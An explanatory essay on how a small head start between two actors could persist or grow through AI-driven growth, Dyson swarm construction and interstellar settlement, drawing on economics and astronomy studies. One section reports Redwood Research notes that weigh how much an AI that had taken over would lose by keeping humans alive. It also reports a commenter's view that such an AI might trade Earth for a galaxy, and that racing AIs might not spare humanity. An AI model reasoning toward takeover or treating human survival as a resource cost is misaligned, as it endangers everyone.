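Here u and v are the rates at which the gaps shrink on their own, through copying and as markets fill up. The leader gains experience from its wider use of AI, which improves its AI at a rate set by β, and better AI widens its use at a rate set by ρ. If u and v are positive, both gaps close when uv is greater than βρ and widen when it is less. For example, if u is 0.15 and v is 0.20, uv is 0.03. If β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, βρ is 0.02 and the gaps close. If β doubles, βρ rises to 0.04 and the gaps widen, however small they were at first.

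Sytsma found two other ways for a lead to grow. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, u becomes negative and the gap in quality becomes self-reinforcing, as in an intelligence explosion. Even if hardware is scarce, a richer leader can widen its lead by spending its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more. Slow investment delays both processes but does not prevent them.

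Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations over 20 years with randomly chosen parameters and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In just over a fifth of the runs, the model's own dynamics closed the gap. In about half, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's. Of these extreme cases, 96% involved AI that sped up its own improvement, and most of the others came from reinvestment in hardware. A longer head start hardly affected whether the gap grew, but made growing gaps more extreme.

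These figures depend heavily on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters. They are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. Sytsma drew the self-improvement term evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion built in. Sytsma had no evidence for the values of β and ρ, and drew each evenly from 0 to 1. Their product then averages 0.25, while uv can't exceed 0.11 when u is positive. With these ranges, a large majority of runs were bound to diverge, so the condition for divergence is more informative than the number of runs that met it.

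If B's only disadvantage is that it has less AI and machinery at work, and it copies A's improvements immediately, then in the model x stays at zero and z fades at rate v, which Sytsma put between 0.09 and 0.36 a year. Within five years B's share would recover from 41% to between 44% and 49%. This is probably too optimistic, because Sytsma based v on earlier technologies, particularly smartphones, which took about four years to spread from 10% to 50% of people. Such a gap closes because nearly everyone ends up with a phone and few people need several. Factories that build more factories can keep multiplying until they run out of resources. If v is close to zero for them, B's ratio stays at 0.71.

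If B cannot copy A's improvements, the gap could widen, because B's smaller industry also gives it less experience to learn from. Sytsma's model does not explicitly represent trade in goods or how technology spreads, and according to the report, trade might make the gaps larger or smaller.

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could avoid being left far behind by acting once the leader's income was five times its own, for instance by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. In the runs that had been heading for a hundredfold gap, strong measures prevented that gap within 20 years in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% with it. Earlier action worked better. By this standard B has some time to act, because A is only 1.4 times its size when the limit stops slowing B. But such measures are hostile, and A could also take them against B.

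### Bombed cities and portage towns

Nobody has observed two actors like A and B, but economists have studied how long cities' historical advantages and losses last. Two well-known studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Neither is evidence of how industry in space would grow, but the difference between them is useful.

Davis and Weinstein (2001), in *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, studied about 300 Japanese cities after the Second World War. Allied bombing had devastated some of them and left about 80% virtually untouched. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per person to isolate the effect of bombing on each city's growth from 1940 to 1947, then compared this effect with the city's growth from 1947 to 1960. They found a coefficient of −1.0, so a city that had lost 10% relative to others later gained about 10% relative to them. When they allowed for growth before the war, the coefficient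 was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.0 by 1965. The typical bombed city had therefore regained its relative size within 20 years. Government money for reconstruction made little difference.

Most of the lost population had fled rather than died, so the recovery may simply have been people going home. Davis and Weinstein answered this objection with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By their figures, the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Both cities returned to their earlier growth trends, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer. Davis and Weinstein explain this by arguing that bombing does not change what makes a location good, such as a harbour, a river or a large plain.

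Later research indicates that recovery is not automatic. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years, but they attribute this to the advantages of being near other people and businesses, and their model has an alternative equilibrium. According to a summary in Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's did, but those in East Germany did not follow the same pattern.

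*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies American towns that had lost their original purpose. Before railways, traders moved goods by river, and at rapids they had to unload their boats and carry the cargo overland, which is called portage. Towns grew up at these sites, many of them on the fall line, where rivers in the southeastern US drop to the coastal plain. The paper compares these towns with places along the same rivers that had similar land but no rapids.

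The portage trade disappeared long ago. The average fall-line county's share of water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13.1% in 1880 to 2.6% in 1930. Yet the towns did not shrink relative to other places. Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, are both on the fall line, and Chicago and Louisville, Kentucky, began at portages elsewhere. Towns are usually still larger where more land drained into the river above the rapids, and so more farmers once needed to ship their crops.

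Bleakley and Lin considered whether old buildings and other past investments might explain why portage towns persist, but found little evidence for it. Only a small share of today's housing is old enough, and that share is smaller in portage towns than elsewhere. They think it more likely that people and businesses want to be near each other and do not much mind where, so once the rapids had brought them together, nobody had a reason to leave. In a later paper, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they argue more generally that such towns persist because history determined which of several possible long-run outcomes occurred, not because old capital is slow to wear out.

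The two studies are compatible because the cities lost different things. A bombed city lost people and buildings but kept its harbour, which no other city could take over. When a portage town lost its natural advantage, it kept its people and businesses, which had by then become an advantage in themselves. Bleakley and Lin add that Japan's terrain is more varied than the flat land they studied, so Japanese sites are harder to substitute for one another.

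Once its limit no longer slows it, B is like a bombed city in that it has too few machines but technology and prospects as good as A's. It could recover in the same way if good sites in space were still available, as in the model with separate ceilings. But if one asteroid is as good as another, and new factories work best beside existing ones, A's early settlements could have a lasting advantage, as portage towns did.

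Even the Japanese case may be too hopeful a comparison for B. Hiroshima could grow because people and businesses moved there from elsewhere in Japan, but B will not gain A's robots this way. If A builds factories on B's territory, A will probably still direct them, so the territory would recover without B regaining its share.

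## What a delay costs when no one else is expanding

An actor loses least from early restraint when it has no rival. If B were alone in expanding into space, it would lose only the resources that moved out of reach or burned up during its slow start on Earth. In the running example, B reaches A's size half a year late. Suppose B's first probes to other galaxies also leave half a year later than they would have without its limit.

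### Galaxies moving out of reach

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, but a probe can reach a galaxy farther away only if it leaves early enough. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside that limit, which shrinks by about one light year every year.

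The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so if the radius shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion, the volume shrinks by about three times that fraction, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord gives the yearly loss as roughly one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. If B delayed by half a year, it would therefore lose about one part in 10 billion of everything it could ever reach, or one or two galaxies.

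Only a very long delay would put a large fraction of the reachable galaxies out of reach. By Ord's figures, we would lose about 0.02% of them by waiting a million years, about 2% by waiting 100 million years, and about 20% by waiting a billion years. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain reachable. The percentages are nearly the same for slower probes, down to about 2% of the speed of light, because a probe at half the speed of light can reach only half as far, but its range also shrinks half as fast.

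### Why a fixed delay fades

While both actors were doubling yearly on Earth, a half-year delay kept B at 0.71 of A's size. Expansion among the stars can't keep doubling every year, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose that an actor's probes spread in all directions at a constant speed and settle wherever they arrive. After t years they have reached a sphere whose radius is proportional to t and whose volume is proportional to t³. If the actor had started later, it would have reached only this fraction of that volume:

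((t − delay)/t)³

When the delay is much shorter than t, the shortfall is about 3 × delay/t, so it shrinks as time passes.

| Years since the earlier start | Shortfall from a half-year delay | Shortfall from a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 66% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 1 million | 0.00015% | 0.0009% |

Doubling times explain this too. A sphere that has been growing for t years needs another 0.26t years to double in volume. After a thousand years, the next doubling takes 260 years, and half a year is about 0.2% of that.

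The early rows are only illustrative, since only a handful of stars lie within ten light years of the Sun. The Milky Way is also a flat disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars inside it grows roughly in proportion to t² until the probes reach other galaxies. The shortfall is then about 2 × delay/t, which still shrinks as t grows.

If space were not expanding, the shortfall would eventually shrink to almost nothing. In our universe it stops shrinking, because even light that leaves now can never reach galaxies that are more than 16.5 billion light years away today. Using 16.5 billion for t gives a final shortfall of one part in 11 billion for a half-year delay, in line with Ord's rate.

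All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps the same density as space grows. Ord notes that this is the standard model but isn't settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and B's loss would keep shrinking. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving B less time to use what it reached. A half-year delay would still be a trivial part of that time unless the destruction came very soon.

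### Stars burning in the meantime

Stars also use up their fuel while nobody collects the energy. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, measured this loss in human lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives. If computers around each star ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives. By the lower estimate, a delay of half a year would mean about 5 × 10²⁰ fewer lives, more than a billion times the number of people who have ever lived.

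Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could realistically affect would last only years or decades. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's potential, and he estimated that lowering it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

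A delay could help or hurt B overall. If building more carefully on Earth raised B's chance of ever reaching the stars by even one part in a billion, that would outweigh the galaxies it lost through a half-year delay. But if B faced a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year until it left Earth, an extra half-year would reduce its expected future by 0.05%, about five million times the loss from those galaxies. A lone B should therefore worry much more about what might go wrong during the delay than about the galaxies it would lose.

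The energy stars burn away may matter less than Bostrom's figures suggest. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of it. An actor that could do this would arrive to find nearly all of a star's usable energy remaining. Even if B could use only starlight, it would lose little. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a half-year delay would waste roughly one part in 10 billion of its remaining light.

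### How long sparing Earth would take

Christiano made a similar comparison in his essay on the strategy-stealing assumption. He acknowledged that colonizing space sooner gives access to more resources, but considered this unimportant because astronomical events take millions of millennia and our decisions shift colonization by only decades. At Ord's rate, even a 30-year delay would put about six billionths of the reachable universe out of reach.

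Redwood Research expects a much shorter delay than that. It estimates in the notes that if an AI had taken over, keeping humans alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then move people into them and continue expanding. It might have to pause before they were all inside so that environmental damage did not kill them first. Preserving Earth itself would take longer, because more of the growth would have to happen in space. In a reply to a commenter, the author guessed that this would delay expansion by less than three years and probably less than one, a loss of around a billionth of all resources.

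At Ord's rate, a lone actor would lose about one part in 60 billion from a month's delay, one part in 5 billion from a year's, and one part in 1.7 billion from three years'. These delays are guesses from notes that the author calls low-effort. The commenter, who had not done a calculation either, suspected that it would make a big difference whether an AI started building a Dyson swarm from Earth's material or had to begin with the Moon and Mercury. But the loss would be small even if the guesses were far too low. If sparing Earth caused a century's delay, a lone actor would lose one part in 50 million.

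Nearly all of this loss comes from the delay rather than from the resources left untouched. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach. Losing one part in 10 billion of them therefore means losing at least 100 billion stars, while the solar system has only one. If B were alone and patient, it could launch its probes, then leave the whole solar system to Earth's inhabitants and lose almost nothing.

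### Waiting in order to travel faster

A lone actor might choose to wait much longer than half a year. Stuart Armstrong, who studied intergalactic expansion with Anders Sandberg, argued that an efficient civilization should wait and then travel very fast. A probe to a distant galaxy flies for billions of years, so one that launches a little later but flies slightly faster can still arrive first.

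According to Armstrong, a probe's speed is limited mainly by the fuel it needs to brake on arrival. He estimated that probes could travel at about 50% of the speed of light if they braked with nuclear fission, 80% with fusion and 99% with antimatter. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a probe at 80% of light speed can reach about four times as many galaxies as one at 50%, and a probe at 99% nearly eight times as many. Armstrong thought that even a 0.1% increase in speed would justify waiting a million years. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the faster probes would reach about 0.3% more galaxies and the wait would lose only 0.02%.

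Ord uses this reasoning to argue that a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings an improvement of one part in 5 billion in the speed of spacecraft, in the chance of reaching the launch date, or in the quality of what a civilization does in each galaxy.

Armstrong made an exception for the closest galaxies, and several commenters noted that settling them early would provide more resources for research. A sensible plan would probably be to expand nearby while engineers worked on faster probes for longer journeys. If when those later probes launched depended on research and not on the size of B's industry, B's slow start on Earth might not delay them at all.

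### Who would lose more

A billionth of the reachable universe is still about 20 galaxies. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes objected that an AI with a slight preference for saving Earth might still prefer even one more galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. The author replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a tiny fraction of its resources for something even if that fraction is vast in absolute terms. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

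Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, so losing whole galaxies every year gives humanity no reason to rush. This is convincing when the delay brings better safety or faster probes, because their benefits grow with the size of the whole future. It is less convincing when the delay only spares a single planet. B could create many more living worlds in a galaxy than it would save by sparing Earth, so if it valued all living worlds equally, it would lose more by delaying than it gained. The delay is worthwhile only if B values this particular biosphere or objects to destroying it.

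An actor that discounts the future loses far more from a delay than one that doesn't. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a half-year delay reduces the future's value to it by about 0.5%, which is 50 million times the fraction of galaxies lost. It would accept only about a year's delay in return for a 1% better chance of success, whereas Bostrom's utilitarian would accept more than 10 million years. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, but an actor may not be utilitarian, and its leaders may want to see the results themselves.

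An actor that prefers nearby resources also loses more. Earth contains about half the mass of the rocky planets, so leaving it alone would be a major sacrifice for an actor that cared only about the inner solar system. That actor would not lose its favourite places to cosmic expansion, but it would miss the later growth that makes a fixed delay matter less over time.

### When a rival starts earlier

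These calculations compare how much B can use if it starts late with how much it could have used had it started earlier. For a patient actor, the difference is almost nothing. Christiano likewise thought our decisions hardly change how much the universe has to offer. He concluded that they matter mostly by changing how much weight different preferences have in deciding its use, or by causing extinction.

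If A starts on time, it may take the galaxies B would have reached first. B's share might then fall a great deal even if the total does not fall at all. Redwood Research makes an exception to its argument for this kind of case. If several AI systems are in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, any one of them might lose a substantial fraction of its resources by keeping humans alive, and a small wish to keep them alive might not be enough.

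B would lose more than a billion times as much from a fall in its share to 41% as from a half-year delay with no rival. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, a half-year lead is enough for A to get that galaxy instead of B, even after a journey of a billion years.

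## Competition for the Sun's energy and the planets' material

A and B will compete in the solar system long before either reaches another galaxy. They will compete mainly for the Sun's energy, nearly all of which misses Earth. Because of its slow start, B could lose very little in the solar system or nearly everything, depending on how fast industry grows in space and whether B arrives smaller or later.

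### How to build a Dyson swarm

The usual plan is to send out a small factory that builds more factories from the material it finds. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, describes one with four parts: a power station, a plant that turns ore into metal, plastic and propellant, a plant that makes machines from the metal and plastic, and a transport system. The new machines enlarge all four parts. Shubov calculates that after about 50 doublings the factory would consist of 10¹⁹ tons of structures and machinery and produce 3 × 10²⁴ watts, a little under 1% of the Sun's output. Halving those figures 50 times gives a first factory of about 9,000 tons that produces 2.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of two or three nuclear reactors.

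*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a timetable for building a complete swarm. The swarm is made of thin mirrors that orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun and focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. A full sphere at that distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would cover it with 3.9 kg per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

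Construction begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight falling on the solar captors reaches the planet as usable power. A tenth of that power launches material into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest is used for processing or wasted. Half of the material is suitable for captors, and each batch takes five years to become working captors in the right orbit.

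With these figures, one square kilometre of captors can launch enough material in five years for about 670 more. Six such cycles are more than enough to cover the whole sphere. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

The swarm grows by repeated doubling, so it gains almost all of its area near the end. Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes about 55 doublings, and after 45 the swarm has only a thousandth of its final area. The average doubling time is just under seven months. People discussing the paper sometimes mistake the five-year processing time for the doubling time, which makes the growth look far slower than it is.

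The last few years of this timetable are the least believable. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of this part of the paper, raises the problem of heat. Armstrong and Sandberg put the energy needed to pull Mercury apart at 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If machines supplied it over four years and produced waste heat at the planet equal to only a tenth of that energy, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate the heat away, well above the boiling point of iron. With a surface at 1,000 kelvin, shedding the same heat would take more than a thousand years, although the broken-up material would cool faster than an intact planet.

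Such a limit would help B. If heat restricted each actor to removing a fixed amount of material per year from its own half of Mercury, neither could keep doubling its rate of removal. A half-year delay would then be tiny compared with the time the work took. But this would help B only if A left it half of the planet.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes another way to build a swarm, using very simple mirrors and keeping most of the complicated equipment on Mars, on Earth or in Earth orbit. It estimates that construction would take roughly fifty years. Building from asteroids would make cooling easier, because they are small, cold and far apart. The whole asteroid belt has only about a seventieth of the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors, but that is enough for the films they mention, which are a thousandth of a millimetre thick, even with a generous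 allowance for supports.

### How a delay becomes a smaller share

If industry doubles faster in space than it did on Earth, a half-year delay and a size ratio of 0.71 are no longer equivalent. The table shows B's share if it enters space later than A but with as much industry as A brought, and if it enters on the same day with 0.71 times as much.

| Doubling time in space | B one month late | B six months late | Same day, 0.71 of A's size |
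|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| 7 months | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| 3 months | 44% | 20% | 41% |
| 1 month | 33% | 1.5% | 41% |
| 1 week | 5% | almost nothing | 41% |

If industry doubles every month and B starts six months after A, A doubles six times before B begins. B is then 1/64 the size of A, and its share is 1/65, or about 1.5%. If B starts on the same day as A, both grow by the same factor and B keeps its 41% share.

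If entering space required a minimum amount of industry, B would start later than A. In the earlier example, where a launch takes ten units of industry, B launches about four and a half months after A. If industry in space doubles every month, that delay leaves B with about a twentieth of A's industry and a 4% share.

B could try to make up for a late start by sending a larger first expedition. To cancel a lead of six monthly doublings, it would have to send 64 times as much as A sent. B could do this if A's expedition used a ten-thousandth of A's industry, since B would need only 0.64% of its own, but not if A's expedition used 5%. However, if an expedition is small enough for B to send 64 of them, B could have sent one on the day A left. So if B was late because its industry was too small, it probably can't make up the lost time this way.

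These shares also assume that both actors draw on the same supply. If B had a secure reserve of material and an unobstructed part of the sky, it would lose only time.

### Estimates of a first mover's lead

The Effective Altruism Forum post that divides the contest into three stages adapts Armstrong and Sandberg's model to such a race. It estimates that a first mover could have about five times as much energy as the second after some 36 years, near the end of construction. An advantage that large might let the first mover destroy its rival.

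The author also estimated the cost of catching up. Four years after the captors begin to power their own expansion, the first mover has about 80 times its initial area, and after five years about 150 times. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival would need $40 billion to match it after four years and $75 billion after five. The author doubted that the rival could manufacture and launch that much equipment fast enough at any price.

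Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a fivefold lead requires a head start of about a year and a half. B's half-year delay would leave it with 59% as much industry as A and a 37% share. B would lose nearly everything only if industry in space doubled much faster.

Early limits on using Earth's resources might cause a lasting loss of influence. One commenter calculated that a colony of a billion kilograms, doubling every month, would take about four years to grow by the 14 orders of magnitude needed to match Mercury's mass. The commenter also questioned the author's confidence that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. The author conceded that this range was a subjective opinion, based partly on unpublished modelling, and thought that turning asteroid material into captors might take days or weeks instead of five years. Faster processing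 would bring a swarm sooner, but each month of delay would then put B at a greater disadvantage.

Another commenter doubted that one actor could build up such a lead in secret. Today's research on using materials in space comes from small, poorly funded groups, and combining it into an automatic factory would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. The author had given only a 20% chance that anyone could conceal a swarm, and not for long. Secrecy matters for B because an actor that sees its rival leaving can hurry, but one that finds out four years later needs 80 times the money. The commenter also thought that radiation and the difficulty of sending power over planetary distances made permanent control by one actor less likely.

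Davidson asked whether anything about the solar system itself favours the first mover, or whether the post only describes an economy that grows faster as it gets larger. The author agreed that the two were similar, but suggested that a first mover might also seize and defend resources or stop others from leaving Earth.

The author pointed out that collectors closer to the Sun shade those farther out, so rivals may build ever closer until their equipment overheats or melts. A full sphere at half of Mercury's distance from the Sun needs a quarter of the area of one at Mercury's distance, but has to withstand sunlight four times as intense. B could lose power it already had if A built inside B's orbit. With equal technology, B could do the same to A, so the advantage goes to whoever fills the closest workable orbit first.

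### Claims on unclaimed resources

The Grabbing New Resources Argument, in Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, describes a second way one country might outgrow the rest. The country could take control of things nobody yet owns, such as the high seas and, far more importantly, the sunlight that misses Earth. Using all of the Sun's energy could increase output about a billionfold if there were enough raw materials.

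Davidson considers two ways the claims could turn out. In the first, each country takes resources in proportion to its output. A country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the solar system, perhaps because the others realise that it could dominate them if they let it take everything. Nobody's share changes, but a lead that would otherwise have faded becomes permanent. His example is a US that reaches 90% of world output through better technology and claims 90% of the solar system before others catch up.

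The date of the claims therefore matters more to B than the length of its restraint. If the actors divide the solar system after one year of B's slower growth, B has 0.93 of A's industry and gets 48%. After five years it gets 41%. Because the claims would preserve whatever relative positions the actors hold at the time, B has a reason to want the division settled soon, while it is still nearly equal to A.

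In the second case, the winner takes all or nearly all. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. A has a similar lead, with 59% of the two actors' industry, so B's share would fall below 10%. Davidson leaves open which case is more likely. He thinks a leader might overcome resistance by credibly promising not to interfere with other countries' sovereignty, and that moving first might itself bring advantages.

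If B started late, rapid doubling would give A one such advantage. A would end up with almost everything without taking anything from B by force. If both left Earth at the same time and neither could shut the other out, proportional shares would be more likely, because A would have no head start to multiply.

### Scarce sites and blocked launches

The first places worth claiming are probably on the Moon. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the lunar south pole as a focus of competition between the US and China because it probably holds water ice and other useful resources. Getting there first could bring an operational advantage and influence over who uses the area later. An article from Georgia Tech discusses the worry that countries could use safety zones around their equipment to control territory without formally claiming it.

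B might need the Moon's ice for its first factories, even though the amount is negligible compared with what the solar system contains. If A occupied the good sites and B spent three more months setting up somewhere worse, B would miss three monthly doublings and be an eighth of the size it would otherwise have been. Losing a scarce site is therefore important if it delays the start of B's growth, but much less so once B has a factory that can use ordinary rock.

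B also has to launch from Earth, and it may not own the rockets it needs. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's space companies with the East India Companies, and argues that firms at a frontier can gain concentrated market power and exploit unclear laws. If A owned the company that provided most launches, it could delay B by refusing to sell it launches.

More drastically, A could leave first and fill Earth's orbit with debris behind it. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough study by Fin Moorhouse, concludes that this is less of a threat than it seems. Moorhouse thinks a runaway chain of accidental collisions is plausible if launches increase greatly, but that it would add almost nothing to the cost of leaving Earth. Blowing up large satellites would not do much more to stop departures. In both cases, the debris would mainly damage satellites,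 which spend years in it, whereas a departing rocket passes through in minutes.

Moorhouse was somewhat more worried about an actor that launched huge quantities of fine debris after establishing a self-sustaining presence beyond Earth. He estimated that, with today's protection, about a million tons of debris in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes would make ordinary launches unworkable. That is nearly 70 times the mass of everything humans now have in orbit. Better shielding might defeat even a large attack, and nobody could put thousands of tons of debris into orbit quickly without others noticing. In later comments, he wrote that debris was "much less of a big deal" than he first thought, though there might be much better ways to block launches.

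If any of them worked, a short lead would be enough for A to exclude B from space altogether. B's best protection would be to have a factory in space, even a very small one, before A could block access. A 9,000-ton factory already growing there would need nothing from Earth, whereas a much larger one still on the ground would be useless.

### Whether sparing Earth still costs anything

B's limit hardly affects the launch, since a first expedition needs so little energy. A also gains little at this stage from being willing to dig up the Earth. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about seven times as much energy as lifting it off Mercury, and a captor receives nearly seven times as much sunlight at Mercury's distance as at Earth's. With the same efficiency, captors near Mercury could therefore launch their own weight in material more than 40 times as fast as captors near Earth. Other planets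 also have plenty of material. Half of Mercury is enough for Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, and Venus has about 15 times Mercury's mass.

However, a full swarm would block Earth's sunlight, so B has to leave a gap. The size of the gap depends on the Sun's width as well as Earth's, because light reaches Earth from the whole solar disc. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the light on its way to Earth passes through a circle about 429,000 km in radius, which covers 1.4 parts in 100,000 of a sphere around the Sun at that distance. If captors turned edge-on whenever they crossed this circle, B would lose only that fraction of the Sun's output.

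The gap has to follow Earth around its orbit. A simpler rule would keep a fixed ring clear, about 0.74% of the sphere, so that nobody had to track Earth's position. Builders could not keep the ring clear by choice of orbit alone, because anything that orbits the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice each time round. Collectors would have to turn edge-on at each crossing, or hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting.

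Even the ring would reduce B's final share only from 41% to about 40.8% if A did not follow the same rule. The rule could reduce B's share more if B adopted it from the beginning, because growing 0.74% more slowly through all 55 doublings would reduce B's size relative to A by a quarter. But a small swarm barely dims the Earth, so B could wait to adopt the rule until the swarm covered 1% of the sphere. Only six or seven doublings would then remain, so B would lose about 3% of its size relative to A.

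The swarm's heat could also warm Earth. Nearly all the energy that captors collect eventually becomes heat, which they must radiate into space. A complete swarm would emit about as much power as the Sun does now, mostly as infrared. If Earth received that as well as its ordinary sunlight, it would absorb about twice as much energy and warm by roughly 50 °C. Even a swarm that used 1% of the Sun's output would add about 3.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

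B could point its radiators away from Earth or put up a screen that reflected infrared, with a hole to let sunlight through. The screen could sit 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun, where a spacecraft can keep pace with Earth using little fuel. It would have to be almost 1.3 million km wide there, but its area would be only about 0.003% of the swarm's.

Protecting Earth therefore sets B back very little compared with a late start, but B can't do it just by leaving a gap in its own captors. If A's captors covered 59% of the sphere and A left no gap for Earth, they would block 59% of Earth's sunlight. B could replace the missing light with mirrors, using less than a billionth of the power it collected, and its screen would also stop heat from A's captors. A could prevent this by destroying the mirrors or refusing to let B put up the screen.

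## Competition for other stars and galaxies

Nearly everything A and B could ever own depends on who reaches other stars first. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats first-mover interstellar expansion as the last chance for one actor to take control of everything. If the competition reaches this stage, B could start it later than A, with less energy, or both. These two disadvantages have quite different effects on interstellar expansion.

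### When the first arrival takes everything

Suppose A and B launch probes from the same place at the same speed, v, and B starts a time D later. Once both have launched, B's probes stay a distance vD behind A's in every direction. If the probes fly at nearly the speed of light and B is half a year late, the gap is about half a light year, and B reaches every star half a year after A. B gets no stars if each star belongs to whoever arrives first and A has sent a probe to every one.

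This is the simplest form of preemption. A reaches and holds each resource first, so B gets none of it, and this would be true even if B were only a minute late. A half-year delay barely reduces the number of galaxies B can reach, so B would lose almost nothing if A were not there.

B would do much better if it launched from a base far from A's. If the bases are a distance s apart and vD is less than s, B reaches distant stars first in a fraction (1 − vD/s)/2 of all directions, centered on its own side of the sky. From a base 4.2 light years away, about the distance of the nearest star, B would be first in 44% of the sky despite a half-year delay. But planets in the solar system are only light minutes or light hours apart, so launching from a different planet would not help.

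### How long A needs to launch at everything

A cannot launch at every target at once. Let L be the time it needs to do so. If A launches at a steady rate, it has already dealt with a fraction D/L of the targets when B begins. The two actors then divide the rest in proportion to how fast each can launch, so

B's share ≈ (1 − D/L) × r/(1 + r)

where r is B's launching power divided by A's. B gets nothing if D is longer than L. The formula assumes that B can see which targets A has taken and does not waste probes on them.

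Suppose B has 0.71 of A's power and starts half a year after A. B's share is 21% if A needs one year to launch at every star and galaxy, 37% if A needs five years, and almost the 41% it would get without the delay if A needs 50 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how long one civilization would need to launch probes at every bright galaxy within reach, using all the power of a finished Dyson swarm. They considered three kinds of rocket for braking on arrival, and probes without rockets that cosmic expansion would slow down.

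| Braking | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

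The launch time ranges from minutes to millennia almost entirely because of the mass of the replicator, the part of the probe that lands and builds copies of itself. The 500-ton estimate comes from a very conservative design published in 1980, and the 30-gram estimate is a guess based on living things, such as a one-gram acorn, which can build an oak from soil, air and sunlight. The heavier replicator has 17 million times the mass and takes proportionally more energy to launch. The type of rocket, the speed and the number of spare probes change the launch time by a factor of about 15 at most.

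With the light replicator, A finishes months before B starts, and B gets no galaxies. With the heavy one, B's late start reduces its share by less than 0.1%. For fusion rockets, B's outcome could therefore depend on whether engineers can build a replicator lighter than about 22 kg, the mass at which A needs half a year to launch at everything. If A had only 59% of the Sun's output, the threshold would be about 13 kg.

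A might also be unwilling to use all of the Sun's output for launching. At 1%, the six-hour programme would take 25 days, which is still far too quick for B to compete. At 0.1%, it would take about 250 days, and B would get 11%.

If B sees this coming, it can start launching before its swarm is complete. If both swarms double every seven months and B's is half a year behind, B has 55% of A's power at any moment. B could then claim about 36% of the targets by starting to launch on the same day as A. A can therefore preempt B completely only if A's launches take little time and B is unable or unwilling to launch anything until A has finished.

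### Why a galaxy is more than one target

Armstrong and Sandberg's table counts galaxies, but a galaxy contains billions of stars. In their scheme, the first probe to reach a galaxy builds a new Dyson swarm and then launches probes at the other stars. This makes a short lead much less valuable than it appears from the simple geometry.

Suppose A's probe lands on one side of a galaxy 100,000 light years across, and B's lands half a year later, 50,000 light years away. A can't have launched much by then, since Sandberg estimates that a new settlement needs about 40 years before it can use local resources. Each side's next probes will be the first to reach the stars nearer to its own landing site. B could therefore end up with close to half the galaxy, even though A arrived first.

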